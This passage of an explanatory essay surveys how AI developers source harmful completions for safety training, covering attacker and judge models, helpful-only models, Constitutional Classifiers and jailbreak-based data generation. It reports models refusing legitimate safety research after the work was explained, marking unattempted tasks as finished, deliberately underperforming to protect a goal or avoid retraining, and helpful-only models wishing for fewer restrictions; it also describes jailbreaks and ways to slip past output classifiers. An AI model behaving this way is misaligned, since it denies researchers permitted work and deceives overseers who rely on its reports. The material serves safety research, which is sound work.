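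The obvious remedy is to use an attacker at least as capable as the target. For a company training the most capable model available, the only candidate may be a version of that same model without refusal training. The largest developers therefore have a reason to keep a non-refusing model even if they don't need it to write harmful completions.

But aligned models do accept some of this work. GPT-4 helped disguise the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run a series of tests on other models, and in many of them told it to get the tested model to sabotage a task. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models attacked vulnerable software 400 times in what they were told was authorised security testing, and whenever a model refused, one follow-up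 message was enough to get it to comply.

Whether a model refuses to attack seems to depend heavily on how someone describes the job and what the model has to write. A sabotage test requires it to write a plausible workplace scenario, and an attack on software requires commands. A model asked to extract a harmful answer from another model has to handle a request that it was trained to refuse.

### Judging answers

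Refusal training might matter less for a judge, which only has to read. Ko and colleagues tested this with HELP, their benchmark of 196 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which annotators found the unsafe response more helpful than the safe one. The judge has to pick the more helpful response. They randomised the order of the responses, and the models they ran themselves could output only "A" or "B", so these couldn't refuse. Guessing would score 50% on average.

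| Judge | Correct | Pairs correct, of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.39% | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained as an ordinary aligned assistant | 30.10% | 59 |
| ShieldLM, a safety classifier | 50.00% | 98 |
| The aligned Llama after fine-tuning to undo its refusals | 52.55% | 103 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier | 54.08% | 106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained as a helpful-only model | 69.90% | 137 |

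With only 196 pairs, a judge that guessed could easily score anywhere from 43% to 57%, so the two safety classifiers did no better than chance. GPT-4o did far worse than chance. It runs on OpenAI's servers, so it may have been able to refuse, and some of its errors could be refusals. If all its errors were real choices, it picked the safe response 80.6% of the time, which it could hardly have done without telling the two responses apart. Reversing its verdicts would then give that same score, which is better than the helpful-only model's. In that case, GPT-4o can compare these responses but answers a question about helpfulness as if it were about safety.

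Ko and colleagues see the scores as evidence that training with custom safety policies needs a helpful-only judge. The benchmark is weaker evidence than that, because the unsafe response is always the correct choice, so a judge that always chose harmful text would score 100%. The helpful-only model was trained on data in which compliance beat refusal, so some of its advantage may come from a bias toward compliance. Across the models they trained, refusal rate and HELP score had a correlation of −0.93, which is equally consistent with judges becoming fairer as they refuse less and with judges coming to favor compliance. Adding pairs in which the safe response is also the more helpful one would distinguish between these explanations.

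In ordinary refusal training, a judge's preference for safe responses may do no harm. If the developer wants the refusal to win whenever a user asks for a burglary guide, a judge that favours refusals will usually pick the right response, whatever the exact question.

A judge can reward the wrong behavior when the developer's policy differs from the one the judge learned. A company making an assistant for locksmiths might allow detailed answers about opening locks. If the judge still marks those answers as harmful, RL will reward refusals, and the assistant will learn the judge's old policy instead of the company's. The company may not notice, because scores from the same judge will rise throughout training. Deliberative alignment and safe-completions are especially vulnerable, since both depend on a judge that applies a written policy.

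A policy can also be stricter than the judge's own standards. A homework app for children might ban advice on drinking games, which a general-purpose judge could consider harmless. HELP doesn't test this case, and a helpful-only judge has no obvious advantage here. The developer needs a judge that follows whichever policy it is given, and removing refusals is only part of building one.

### Helping with safety research

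Refusals can also hold up safety research that contains no harmful text at all. UK AISI came across this while testing whether models would sabotage research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. Each scenario combined a task with a purpose. The tasks included:

- generating synthetic data for reinforcement learning from human feedback
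- summarising experiments on different versions of a model
- choosing monitors to flag messages in a deployed product

Some of the research had routine aims, such as improving a model's mathematics or fixing its errors in using tools. Other research aimed to change a model's behaviour, such as by stopping it from reporting people to the authorities without good cause, weakening its tendency to preserve itself, or altering its views on particular issues.

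Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research. Claude Opus 4.1 rarely did, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The purpose of the research mattered most. The two models that often refused did so much more often for behavioural research than for routine research. Whether the research would change the assistant itself or some other model made no overall difference. Refusal rates varied between tasks without a clear pattern, so writing training data doesn't seem to have caused the refusals in itself.

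Sometimes the models declined because they disagreed with the research, for example by defending a model's freedom to report wrongdoing. They also said that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training, or that changes to production models and training data needed human approval. In some of these cases, they offered recommendations but wouldn't do the work. When the models worked without a user, they often marked a task as finished without attempting it.

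Souly and colleagues present the refusal rates in charts and give few exact numbers. The test design also affected the rates. Sonnet 4.5, which played the user, sometimes made a harmless task more troubling, for example by turning a mathematics project into one on training models to do pupils' homework. Toning down that model's instructions reduced refusals by the Sonnet model under test but slightly increased those by the Opus preview.

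The researchers also ran into refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't format text describing the test scenarios, on the grounds that this would assist research involving deception or harmful capabilities. Another time, it declined to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, but agreed after a researcher added a file explaining why the work was important. The Opus preview refused even with the explanation.

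Newer models did much better in a follow-up, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026). Claude Mythos Preview and a preview of Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refused across 297 scenarios. Kirk, Souly and colleagues add in the full report of the same name that all the models they tested sometimes completed only part of a task. When asked, the models could also tell the scenarios from real use, so they may behave slightly differently when deployed.

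Anthropic's own tests gave a different result. According to *claude mythos alignment welfare system card* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the model, Mythos Preview refused 18% of requests for help with AI safety research, up from 12% for Opus 4.6. Most of these refusals were partial, and the model still did serious work on the request. UK AISI may have counted similar responses as partly completed tasks, which could explain some of the gap. The two tests also used different requests, so neither figure is a general refusal rate for safety research.

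None of the tasks that Souly and colleagues describe involved writing harmful completions. The closest was generating training data, where the models objected to the data's purpose. So the earlier refusals show that an aligned model may decline to write even harmless data if it disapproves of how the data will be used. The near-zero refusal rates in April 2026 also don't suggest that Mythos Preview would write thousands of burglary guides for a preference dataset.

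*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes an experiment closer to the work of building a safety dataset. The researcher gave four models 100 harmful requests with their context and asked for a harmless rewrite of each, similar in length and technical detail. Developers need these harmless lookalikes to prevent over-refusal. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research", which was the true reason for the request, made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse, but some of its output was incomplete or poor, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the job. Each condition had only three runs, and all four models are now well out of date.

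### When the model can't tell who is asking

The main defence of reluctance is that a model can't verify who is asking. A safety researcher who wants 5,000 burglary guides sends much the same message as someone who wants to train a model to help burglars, so the model treats both requests the same way.

A simple calculation shows when refusing is the better policy. Let $q$ be the share of people sending a given request who mean harm, $b$ the benefit of helping an honest one, and $h$ the added harm from helping a malicious one. Helping does more good than harm if

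$$(1-q)\,b > q\,h, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If one misuse does 999 times as much harm as an honest use does good, the model should help only when fewer than one requester in 1,000 is malicious. For instructions that could help someone cause mass deaths, almost no realistic share of malicious requesters is low enough to justify helping.

Public uncensored models will answer milder requests, such as one for a burglary guide, from anyone. A refusal from a leading model therefore prevents little harm, which makes $h$ small, and researchers can use the uncensored models instead, which makes $b$ small too. $b$ is larger when the researcher needs something that only a strong model can do, such as writing attacks that would test another strong model, but a malicious user would also gain most from that ability.

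Refusals depend more on how a request is worded than on who makes it. Two models declined a harmless task when the request mentioned safety research, while four models attacked software when the user claimed to be authorised. Anyone can make either claim, so a dishonest user can try several descriptions and keep the one that works, while an honest researcher may state the real purpose and be refused. A company can do better by checking customers' identities and giving approved researchers a less restricted model, because this leaves the decision to people who can check evidence from outside the conversation.

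Refusals also make models harder for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that counted refusals as failures and one that included substitute answers from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. These tests were meant to measure ability rather than collect harmful text, so a safety researcher working on the same subjects could expect at least as many refusals.

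It is harder to say whether the protection outweighs this drawback. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers 19 leading models, treats as an open question whether refusals in biology mainly hold back legitimate research. Its prompts cover both human drug targets and pathogens, and a single refusal rate would not show which kind a model refuses. A model that refuses both is safe in a narrow sense but of little use to a vaccine laboratory.

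Refusals hinder outside researchers more than the companies that train the models. A company can use a version of its model from before refusal training to write, attack or judge, so its released model can refuse without slowing the company's safety work. A university group with access only to the released model has to pay for many attempts to get a few successes, ask the company for special access, or use a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

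## Models trained never to refuse

A company that trains its own models can avoid most of the trouble with refusals by keeping a helpful-only model, which has been trained to follow instructions but has not been trained to refuse any. Anthropic has used such models since 2022, and OpenAI has described similar ones. Other models could do some of the same work, but a few tasks seem to need a strong model that doesn't refuse. Making one takes more than leaving refusals out of the fine-tuning data, because the model may still refuse. Training it to comply can also change its behaviour in other ways.

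### Answer, criticise, revise

Crowdworkers giving feedback on Anthropic's early assistant rewarded it for evading harmful requests. As a result, it often refused controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation once a user had raised something objectionable. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic aimed to train a model that declines harmful requests and explains why, without human labels for harm.

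It started from a model that it had trained with human feedback on helpfulness alone. The paper's example is a user who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi:

1. The helpful-only model gives a [harmful answer].
2. A written instruction asks the model what is harmful about its answer. It replies that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
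4. The developers can repeat the criticism and the revision, each time drawing a principle at random from a short list.
5. They pair the original request with the last revision and fine-tune a pretrained model on many such pairs.

The new model is trained only on the revisions, not on the harmful answers, so this stage is SFT on good responses that were produced in an unusual way.

In the RL stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the better one according to one of the principles. Those choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, train a preference model that then scores responses in RL. The fine-tuned model has already learned from the revisions, so many of the rejected responses were presumably only mildly harmful.

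Anthropic had replaced tens of thousands of human labels for harm with about ten written principles, and crowdworkers still found the final model less harmful than models trained on human feedback that were about equally helpful. The crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which favored the final model.

It's less clear that the method needed a harmful draft. Anthropic found that criticising the draft before rewriting it gave less harmful results than rewriting it directly, but both versions began with the same kind of draft, so the comparison doesn't show whether a harmful one was needed. Deliberative alignment later showed that a model can read a policy and give a good answer at the first attempt. An aligned model asked about the wifi today would decline in step 1, leaving nothing to criticise, but a developer who only wants refusals would already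 have one.

### From written rules to a classifier

An output classifier does need harmful answers, because it has to recognise them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic produced them for classifiers that guard Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The process has six steps:

1. **Rules.** The developers write a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes school chemistry. The second list also contains other crimes, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier has only one job.
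2. **Queries.** A helpful-only model writes queries on all the topics.
3. **Answers.** The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the queries.
4. **Cleaning.** Another model removes accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues warn that even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or drifts off the subject, and that such examples can make the classifier worse.
5. **Variation.** Software and models translate and paraphrase the examples, change the instructions around them, and wrap them in known jailbreaks.
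6. **Attacks.** A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones.

The cleaning step matters because the labels come from the instructions given to the model that writes the answers. If that model refuses when told to write a harmful answer, the refusal is labeled "harmful", and the classifier may learn to block refusals.

The output classifier reads an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Its training loss is

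$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{NTP}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. $p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate after the first $T'$ tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_{BCE}$ grows as that estimate moves away from the label. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the classifier good at predicting text. The developers need only one label per answer, but the classifier has to predict it from every opening fragment. In a test on 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, the system cut off 117 responses only after they had revealed harmful information.

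Researchers also used helpful-only models to grade jailbreaks. They collected helpful-only answers to each test question, to establish what an unguarded model would reveal, and checked how much of that content a jailbroken answer contained. They discarded test attacks that failed even against a helpful-only model. They also compared helpful-only answers to a prompt before and after rewording, to check that its meaning had survived. A small uncensored model could write training examples, but it would be a poor basis for these comparisons because its answers would contain only what a weak model knows.

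The same model was a poor starting point for the classifier. When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku on identical data, the base model outperformed both the aligned and the helpful-only versions. They suggest that assistant training teaches a model a notion of harm that conflicts with the narrow definition in the rules.

### How well the classifiers worked

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. But this early system blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much to be usable.

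An improved version, focused on chemical weapons, had a much longer list of harmless topics. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while refusing only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The classifiers still wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. As with HaloGuard, the harmless examples mattered a great deal, making the classifiers over 40% more robust at the same rate of false alarms.

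Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the attackers' prompts against different versions of Claude. About 16% succeeded against the helpful-only model, 14% against the model with refusal training, and 0.5% against the model with both classifiers. The small gap between the first two understates the effect of refusal training, because many attackers had reworded the questions until they seemed innocent, and even the helpful-only model then gave little that counted as harmful. These figures don't measure performance on plain requests, which refusal training handles well.

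### What the successor changed

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the old design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that nobody could interpret it without the question. The old output classifier checked only the answer. The new system has an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation before it. The existing input classifier could do this without special training.

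Running a larger classifier on every exchange took 50% more compute, so the researchers added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to it. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on Claude's activations. The table shows compute use relative to the old system.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
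| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly saves compute, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker than the precise vulnerability rates suggest. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old system and only one in the last, but they made far fewer attempts on the last. At the old rate, those 198,000 attempts would have found about four, so luck could explain part of the drop. No attacker in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the last system. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

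The probe also needed a different loss. The training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin with several innocent sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust those sentences too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token $t$ a weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, with higher scores meaning more harmful, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 1$, the value they used, a token scored at +2 counts about 400 times as much as one scored at −4. In a burglary guide that opens with some history of locks, nearly all the training signal comes from the part about breaking in.

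Cunningham and colleagues still generated their training data, including the harmful text, the way Sharma and colleagues had. About a quarter of that data was enough to train the probe, and adding more didn't improve it.

### Training data for monitors

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) needed similar data to test whether a model trained to spot one kind of harm gets better at spotting others, including dangerous actions by an AI system itself. They used a helpful-only model in the first three of their four data generation stages "to avoid refusals".

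The model generated 10 kinds of user and 200 scenarios, half that a cybersecurity policy would block and half that it would allow. It then wrote 15 short dialogues for each combination of user, scenario and verdict, producing 53,333 of a possible 60,000. Claude Opus 4.5, presumably in a helpful-only version, graded each dialogue on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether it involved fraud. Removing the dialogues whose grades didn't match the intended verdict left 46,623, or 87%.

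The assistant always complies in the dialogues to be blocked, because Martin and Roger wanted a monitor to recognise both sides of an unsafe exchange.

A small Qwen model trained only on the cybersecurity dialogues improved 75% as much at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents as a model trained directly on that task. But after learning to recognise harmful requests, it sometimes flagged them even when the prompt asked only whether the user was French. Further training on ordinary instructions mostly fixed this.

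### How developers make a helpful-only model

Companies have published little about how they build these models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes how OpenAI built its helpful-only GPT-4o. OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from the data it used after pretraining, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query.

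The paper is about emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. For example, a model that learns to give bad advice about car maintenance may start recommending bank robbery to people who need money. OpenAI's researchers tested the helpful-only GPT-4o on 44 prompts that tend to bring out such behaviour, and it scored 7% for misalignment. The failures fell in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

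The kind of training that follows also matters. Fine-tuning on bad advice made the ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o about equally misaligned. When the researchers used RL to reward bad advice in the reasoning model o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in RL, where it learns from its own responses. OpenAI had trained this helpful-only o3-mini without safety data, yet it still refused requests in some domains.

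The fullest public recipe comes from Ko and colleagues at the Korean company Naver. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B base model on two public datasets, after editing both:

- **Ordinary conversations, for SFT.** A classifier finds refusals, and the developers cut each conversation off at the first one.
- **Preference pairs, for DPO.** The developers delete pairs in which the chosen response refuses, but keep those in which only the rejected one does, since they teach the model not to refuse.
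- **Extra preference pairs.** They take the tenth of the remaining pairs whose rejected response most clearly complies, and add copies with a refusal from GPT-4o mini in its place.

The last step adds refusals because they are easier to generate than compliant answers, but Ko and colleagues also propose a way to get more compliant answers. They could generate them with their first helpful-only model, keep the useful ones with a filter, and train a better helpful-only model on those.

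The table shows the effect of each step. The refusal rate is an average over four sets of prompts, some of which only sound harmful.

| SFT data | Preference data | Refusals | Knowledge test (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | 71.0% | 63.4 | 52.0 |
| Unedited | Unedited | 53.0% | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| No refusals | None | 28.8% | 63.4 | 49.7 |
| No refusals | Unedited | 29.7% | 63.8 | 67.6 |
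| No refusals | No chosen refusals | 17.8% | 63.6 | 68.2 |
| No refusals | As above, plus extra pairs | 15.1% | 63.5 | 66.3 |

Most of the drop in refusals came from deleting refusals from the SFT data, and the model lost little general ability. For comparison, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the second row on harmful data to remove its refusals. That brought refusals down to 21.6%, but its maths score fell from 63.2 to 23.4. Removing refusals from the data before training seems to preserve ability much better than removing them from the model afterwards, although they tried only one method of removing them afterwards.

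The filter probably removed many ordinary answers, because it flagged 42% of the turns in the conversation data as refusals, which seems too many for everyday use of ChatGPT. It also couldn't distinguish a refusal on safety grounds from an honest admission of ignorance. On a test of obscure facts, the ordinary model left 20.0% of questions unanswered, while the helpful-only model left 2.4%. Ko and colleagues point out that the two models were about equally accurate on the questions they answered. But both were right less than 5% of the time, so the share of all questions answered wrongly rose from about 76% to 93%. Many burglary guides written by such a model will likewise give wrong information with confidence.

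The recipe still shows that a model can be trained not to refuse without a collection of harmful completions. Ko and colleagues started from a base model, conversations that others had already screened for toxic content, and refusals. This resolves a worry about the four-step argument, that nobody could ever begin if only a model that doesn't refuse could supply harmful completions and making such a model required them.

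### What else changes when the refusals go

In June 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a study of how helpful-only models behave outside their intended uses. They tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested two public models, Jinx-32B (a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B) and a Qwen3.5 model whose weights had been edited to remove its refusals.

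Jinx was often badly misaligned. Its responses recommended crimes, expressed a wish for world domination, and sometimes cited made-up instructions telling it to ignore human laws. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 was misaligned much less often and less severely, usually expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. That wish is a natural result of training a model never to refuse, but it could be dangerous in a more capable model. The edited Qwen model was also somewhat misaligned.

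Other faults affect the writing of harmful completions more directly. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. After complying, Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often disowned the answer if the user asked about it. Most of the models kept complying when a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) told them to refuse harmful requests, though they obeyed other system prompts. This makes it harder for a developer to get both halves of a preference pair in one style by switching one model's instructions, because the model would often comply when told to refuse.

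Qwen's developers trained it not to discuss topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. With reasoning switched on, the ordinary Qwen3.5 model refused or followed the party's line on 93.5% of test questions, and 72.5% of its responses followed the line. The edited version never refused, but 96.5% of its responses followed the line. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 neither refused nor followed the line on any question. Removing refusals reveals whatever the model would otherwise have said, which isn't always neutral.

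To find the cause of these faults, the researchers made their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used SFT and RL to train the models to comply with harmful prompts, and included mathematics problems to preserve general ability. Many of the same faults appeared, and misalignment generally grew as training went on. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the compliance data with harmless examples, and the models did not comply with harmful requests much more often or become badly misaligned. This showed that the faults came from the compliance data rather than from fine-tuning in general.

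The source of that data also seems to matter. The researchers trained one Qwen model on answers from three different models, including both helpful-only and jailbroken ones. The amount of misalignment differed even though the prompts were the same and a filter kept only harmful answers. They consider these experiments too cursory for firm conclusions. Tone may be one reason for the difference. In another researcher's informal tests, plainly worded compliance caused much less misalignment than eager or obedient compliance.

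### Giving the model a character

The researchers suspected that training against refusals changes only surface behaviour, so the model complies but still describes itself as one that would refuse. They therefore wrote a constitution for a helpful-only model and trained on it. In one version, they added questions and answers about the constitution to the SFT and RL data. In another, they also fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution, before RL.

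| Problem | Existing models that showed it | The researchers' own models after character training |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | Jinx, edited Qwen, Sonnet 4 | Reduced |
| Leftover refusals | Sonnet 4.5, sometimes Opus 4.5 | Compliance stayed high |
| Regret after complying | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 | Reduced, and very rare with the documents |
| Ignoring an instruction to refuse | Most | Reduced |
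| Following the party's line | Jinx, edited Qwen | Reduced in the Qwen models |
| Agreeing with a user's delusions | Jinx, edited Qwen, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 | Still common |
| Underperforming on purpose | Opus 4.5 | More common with the documents |

The last row comes from a test in which a model does simple arithmetic after reading that a high score would interfere with its assigned goal. Models trained on the documents deliberately did badly more often than ordinary models, apparently because a stronger character gave them something to protect. A few did badly on purpose even when their instructions contained no goal, after inventing one such as avoiding retraining.

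The new character was also incomplete. When asked whether their developers had trained them to be harmless or only helpful, the models often answered "harmless". Their replies to users who mentioned a bereavement or a breakup were less sympathetic than those of ordinary assistants, although a system prompt asking for compassion partly restored the sympathy. The researchers looked for hidden triggers that might bring the misalignment back, such as a run of harmful requests, but found that it increased only slightly in the models trained on the documents.

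How much these faults matter depends on the job. A model writing 50,000 burglary guides doesn't need to hold a long conversation, and a filter can remove the occasional refusal. But Anthropic's pipeline also had a helpful-only model write the harmless answers, and misalignment could affect those without anyone noticing. The risk is greater if a model acts as a judge or works on other models' training, because its own views may influence the result.

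### Base models as a substitute

Using a base model to write harmful completions avoids the work of building a helpful-only model, but base models refuse many harmful requests even without refusal training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions. They refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harm rather than refusing at random.

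Neuwinger and colleagues later found refusal rates near zero in most of their base models. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting refusals, and base models are very sensitive to the wording and format of a prompt. Pythia, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format, but all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. A base model continues the kind of document its prompt appears to come from, and in documents about polite assistants, the assistant often declines. One commenter suggested that a base model would refuse less if the prompt described a "henchman" instead.

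Some of the refusals may come from ChatGPT responses, which are now widespread on the web. Developers also filter unsafe material out of pretraining text, and some add examples of instructions and answers, so a modern base model may already be partly an assistant. Neither explanation accounts for the original LLaMA's refusals. Its web data predates ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some consisted only of a claim that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

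Base models' bigger problem is that they follow instructions poorly. The base version of Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the format its chat version expects, and Kissane and colleagues had to adjust the format to get usable responses. LLaMA also sometimes just repeated the instruction. Teaching a base model to follow instructions doesn't guarantee that it will comply with harmful ones. The researchers in the Fellows Program fine-tuned several base models only on harmless mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, but some often refused harmful ones. This may be why OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini still refused in some domains despite being trained without safety data. Training base models to comply with harmful requests overcame these refusals, but often left them more misaligned than the same training left aligned models.

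Base models could still be a source of harmful completions even though they refuse some requests. If a base model refuses 48% of requests and half of its other responses are unusable, a developer needs about 19,000 attempts to get 5,000 harmful completions, roughly as many as with Mistral-7B. Base models' rambling answers would be better suited to preference pairs than to training an output classifier, which has to recognise the fluent answers a jailbroken assistant would give.

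## Jailbroken and uncensored models as sources

Companies rarely release helpful-only models, so most outside researchers need another source of harmful completions. Some jailbreak an aligned model, which makes it comply without changing its weights. Others fine-tune an aligned model until it stops refusing, or download an uncensored one. All of these methods can produce thousands of harmful answers cheaply, but the answers have different defects, and how much a defect matters can depend on the kind of training data they are used for.

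### Aligned models made to comply at run time

A jailbroken model can write both halves of a preference pair. Chae and colleagues built an attack named RAAI for this purpose. They give a model a harmful prompt and use its refusal as the chosen response. They then use the attack to make the same model answer the prompt, and that harmful answer becomes the rejected response. They keep the pair only if a safety classifier rates the refusal safe and the harmful answer unsafe. The method doesn't require training a second model or labeling anything by hand.

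Under attack, Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of harmful answers rose from 2.15% to 61.04%, though the detailed results average closer to 69%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 4.69% to 58.50%, and Mistral-7B's from 26.76% to 59.68%. At Llama's new rate, collecting 5,000 harmful answers would take about 8,200 attempts instead of 233,000. Those answers should also cover more topics than answers from plain sampling. But the rates depend on the judge. On one benchmark, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 43.75% of Llama's answers as harmful, while GPT-4o flagged 63.12%.

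To test the pairs as training data, Chae and colleagues took 2,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's crowdworker data and used SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T'}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $T$ and $T'$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen one should lead. SimPO has no reference model, and it divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Refusals are usually short and harmful answers long. Without the division, a long answer would look improbable just because it has more tokens, and the pair would seem correctly ordered before any training.

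The researchers compared RAAI with three other attacks, each of which has a flaw as a source of text. One tends to produce theatrical prose, and another often cuts answers short or breaks their grammar. The third writes fluently but needs access to the model's internals, and its software doesn't support Mistral. The table shows, as percentages, how often each attack produced harmful answers and how often two other models, Alpaca and Mistral, gave harmful answers after training on data from that attack.

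| Source of rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B under this attack | Alpaca after training | Mistral-7B under this attack | Mistral-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no training | 2.15 | 37.14 | 26.76 | 35.35 |
| Attack with theatrical answers | 1.89 | 31.35 | 59.03 | 18.74 |
| Attack with truncated answers | 48.68 | 10.50 | 28.67 | 41.20 |
| Attack needing model internals | 28.50 | 12.24 | – | – |
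| RAAI | 61.04 | 7.63 | 59.68 | 16.88 |

RAAI's data produced the safest version of each model. Scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 0.2 points, but such tests don't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

Chae and colleagues credit RAAI's results to the fluency and consistent harmfulness of its answers. The table supports consistency better than fluency. Truncated answers made Alpaca slightly safer than fluent ones did, and theatrical answers worked almost as well as RAAI's on Mistral. The results track each attack's success rate much more closely. The truncating attack barely raised Mistral's harmful rate, and its data left Mistral less safe than before training. For Alpaca, ranking the trained models by safety gives the same order as ranking the attacks by their success on Llama-3.1. That match is only suggestive, since Llama-3.1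 is newer than Alpaca and there are only four attacks to compare. But it fits the idea that a rejected answer has to comply and doesn't have to be well written.

The experiment is weaker evidence that developers need such an attack. Chae and colleagues left Llama and Qwen out of the training test because these models were already so well aligned that more training would show little benefit. They did train Mistral, but it gives harmful answers to about a quarter of harmful requests even without an attack, so ordinary sampling could have supplied its rejected answers. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters. Every source in the comparison was an attack, so the results don't show whether a helpful-only model would have done better.

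Larger and better-aligned models can also learn from their own jailbroken answers. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests from public datasets and combined them with about 20 styles of attack, giving 61,830 prompts. Each model answered the training prompts, and its unsafe answers became the rejected responses in its own DPO dataset. Two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, wrote the chosen responses.

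Training on about 2,000 pairs cut the success rate of attacks by 10% to 30%, and cost $3 for the smallest models and $20 for the largest. The tests used topics and attack styles absent from the training data, so the models hadn't just memorised particular attacks. Llama Guard 3 labelled which attacks succeeded, and its labels matched those of human raters 78% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

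This result may help explain a puzzling one in *More is Less*, where taking the chosen answers from another model produced some of the least safe models. Unlike that study, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept only rejected answers that were actually unsafe. This favours the explanation that some of the rejected answers in *More is Less* were good refusals, though the two experiments also used different models, prompts and tests.

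### Aligned models fine-tuned to stop refusing

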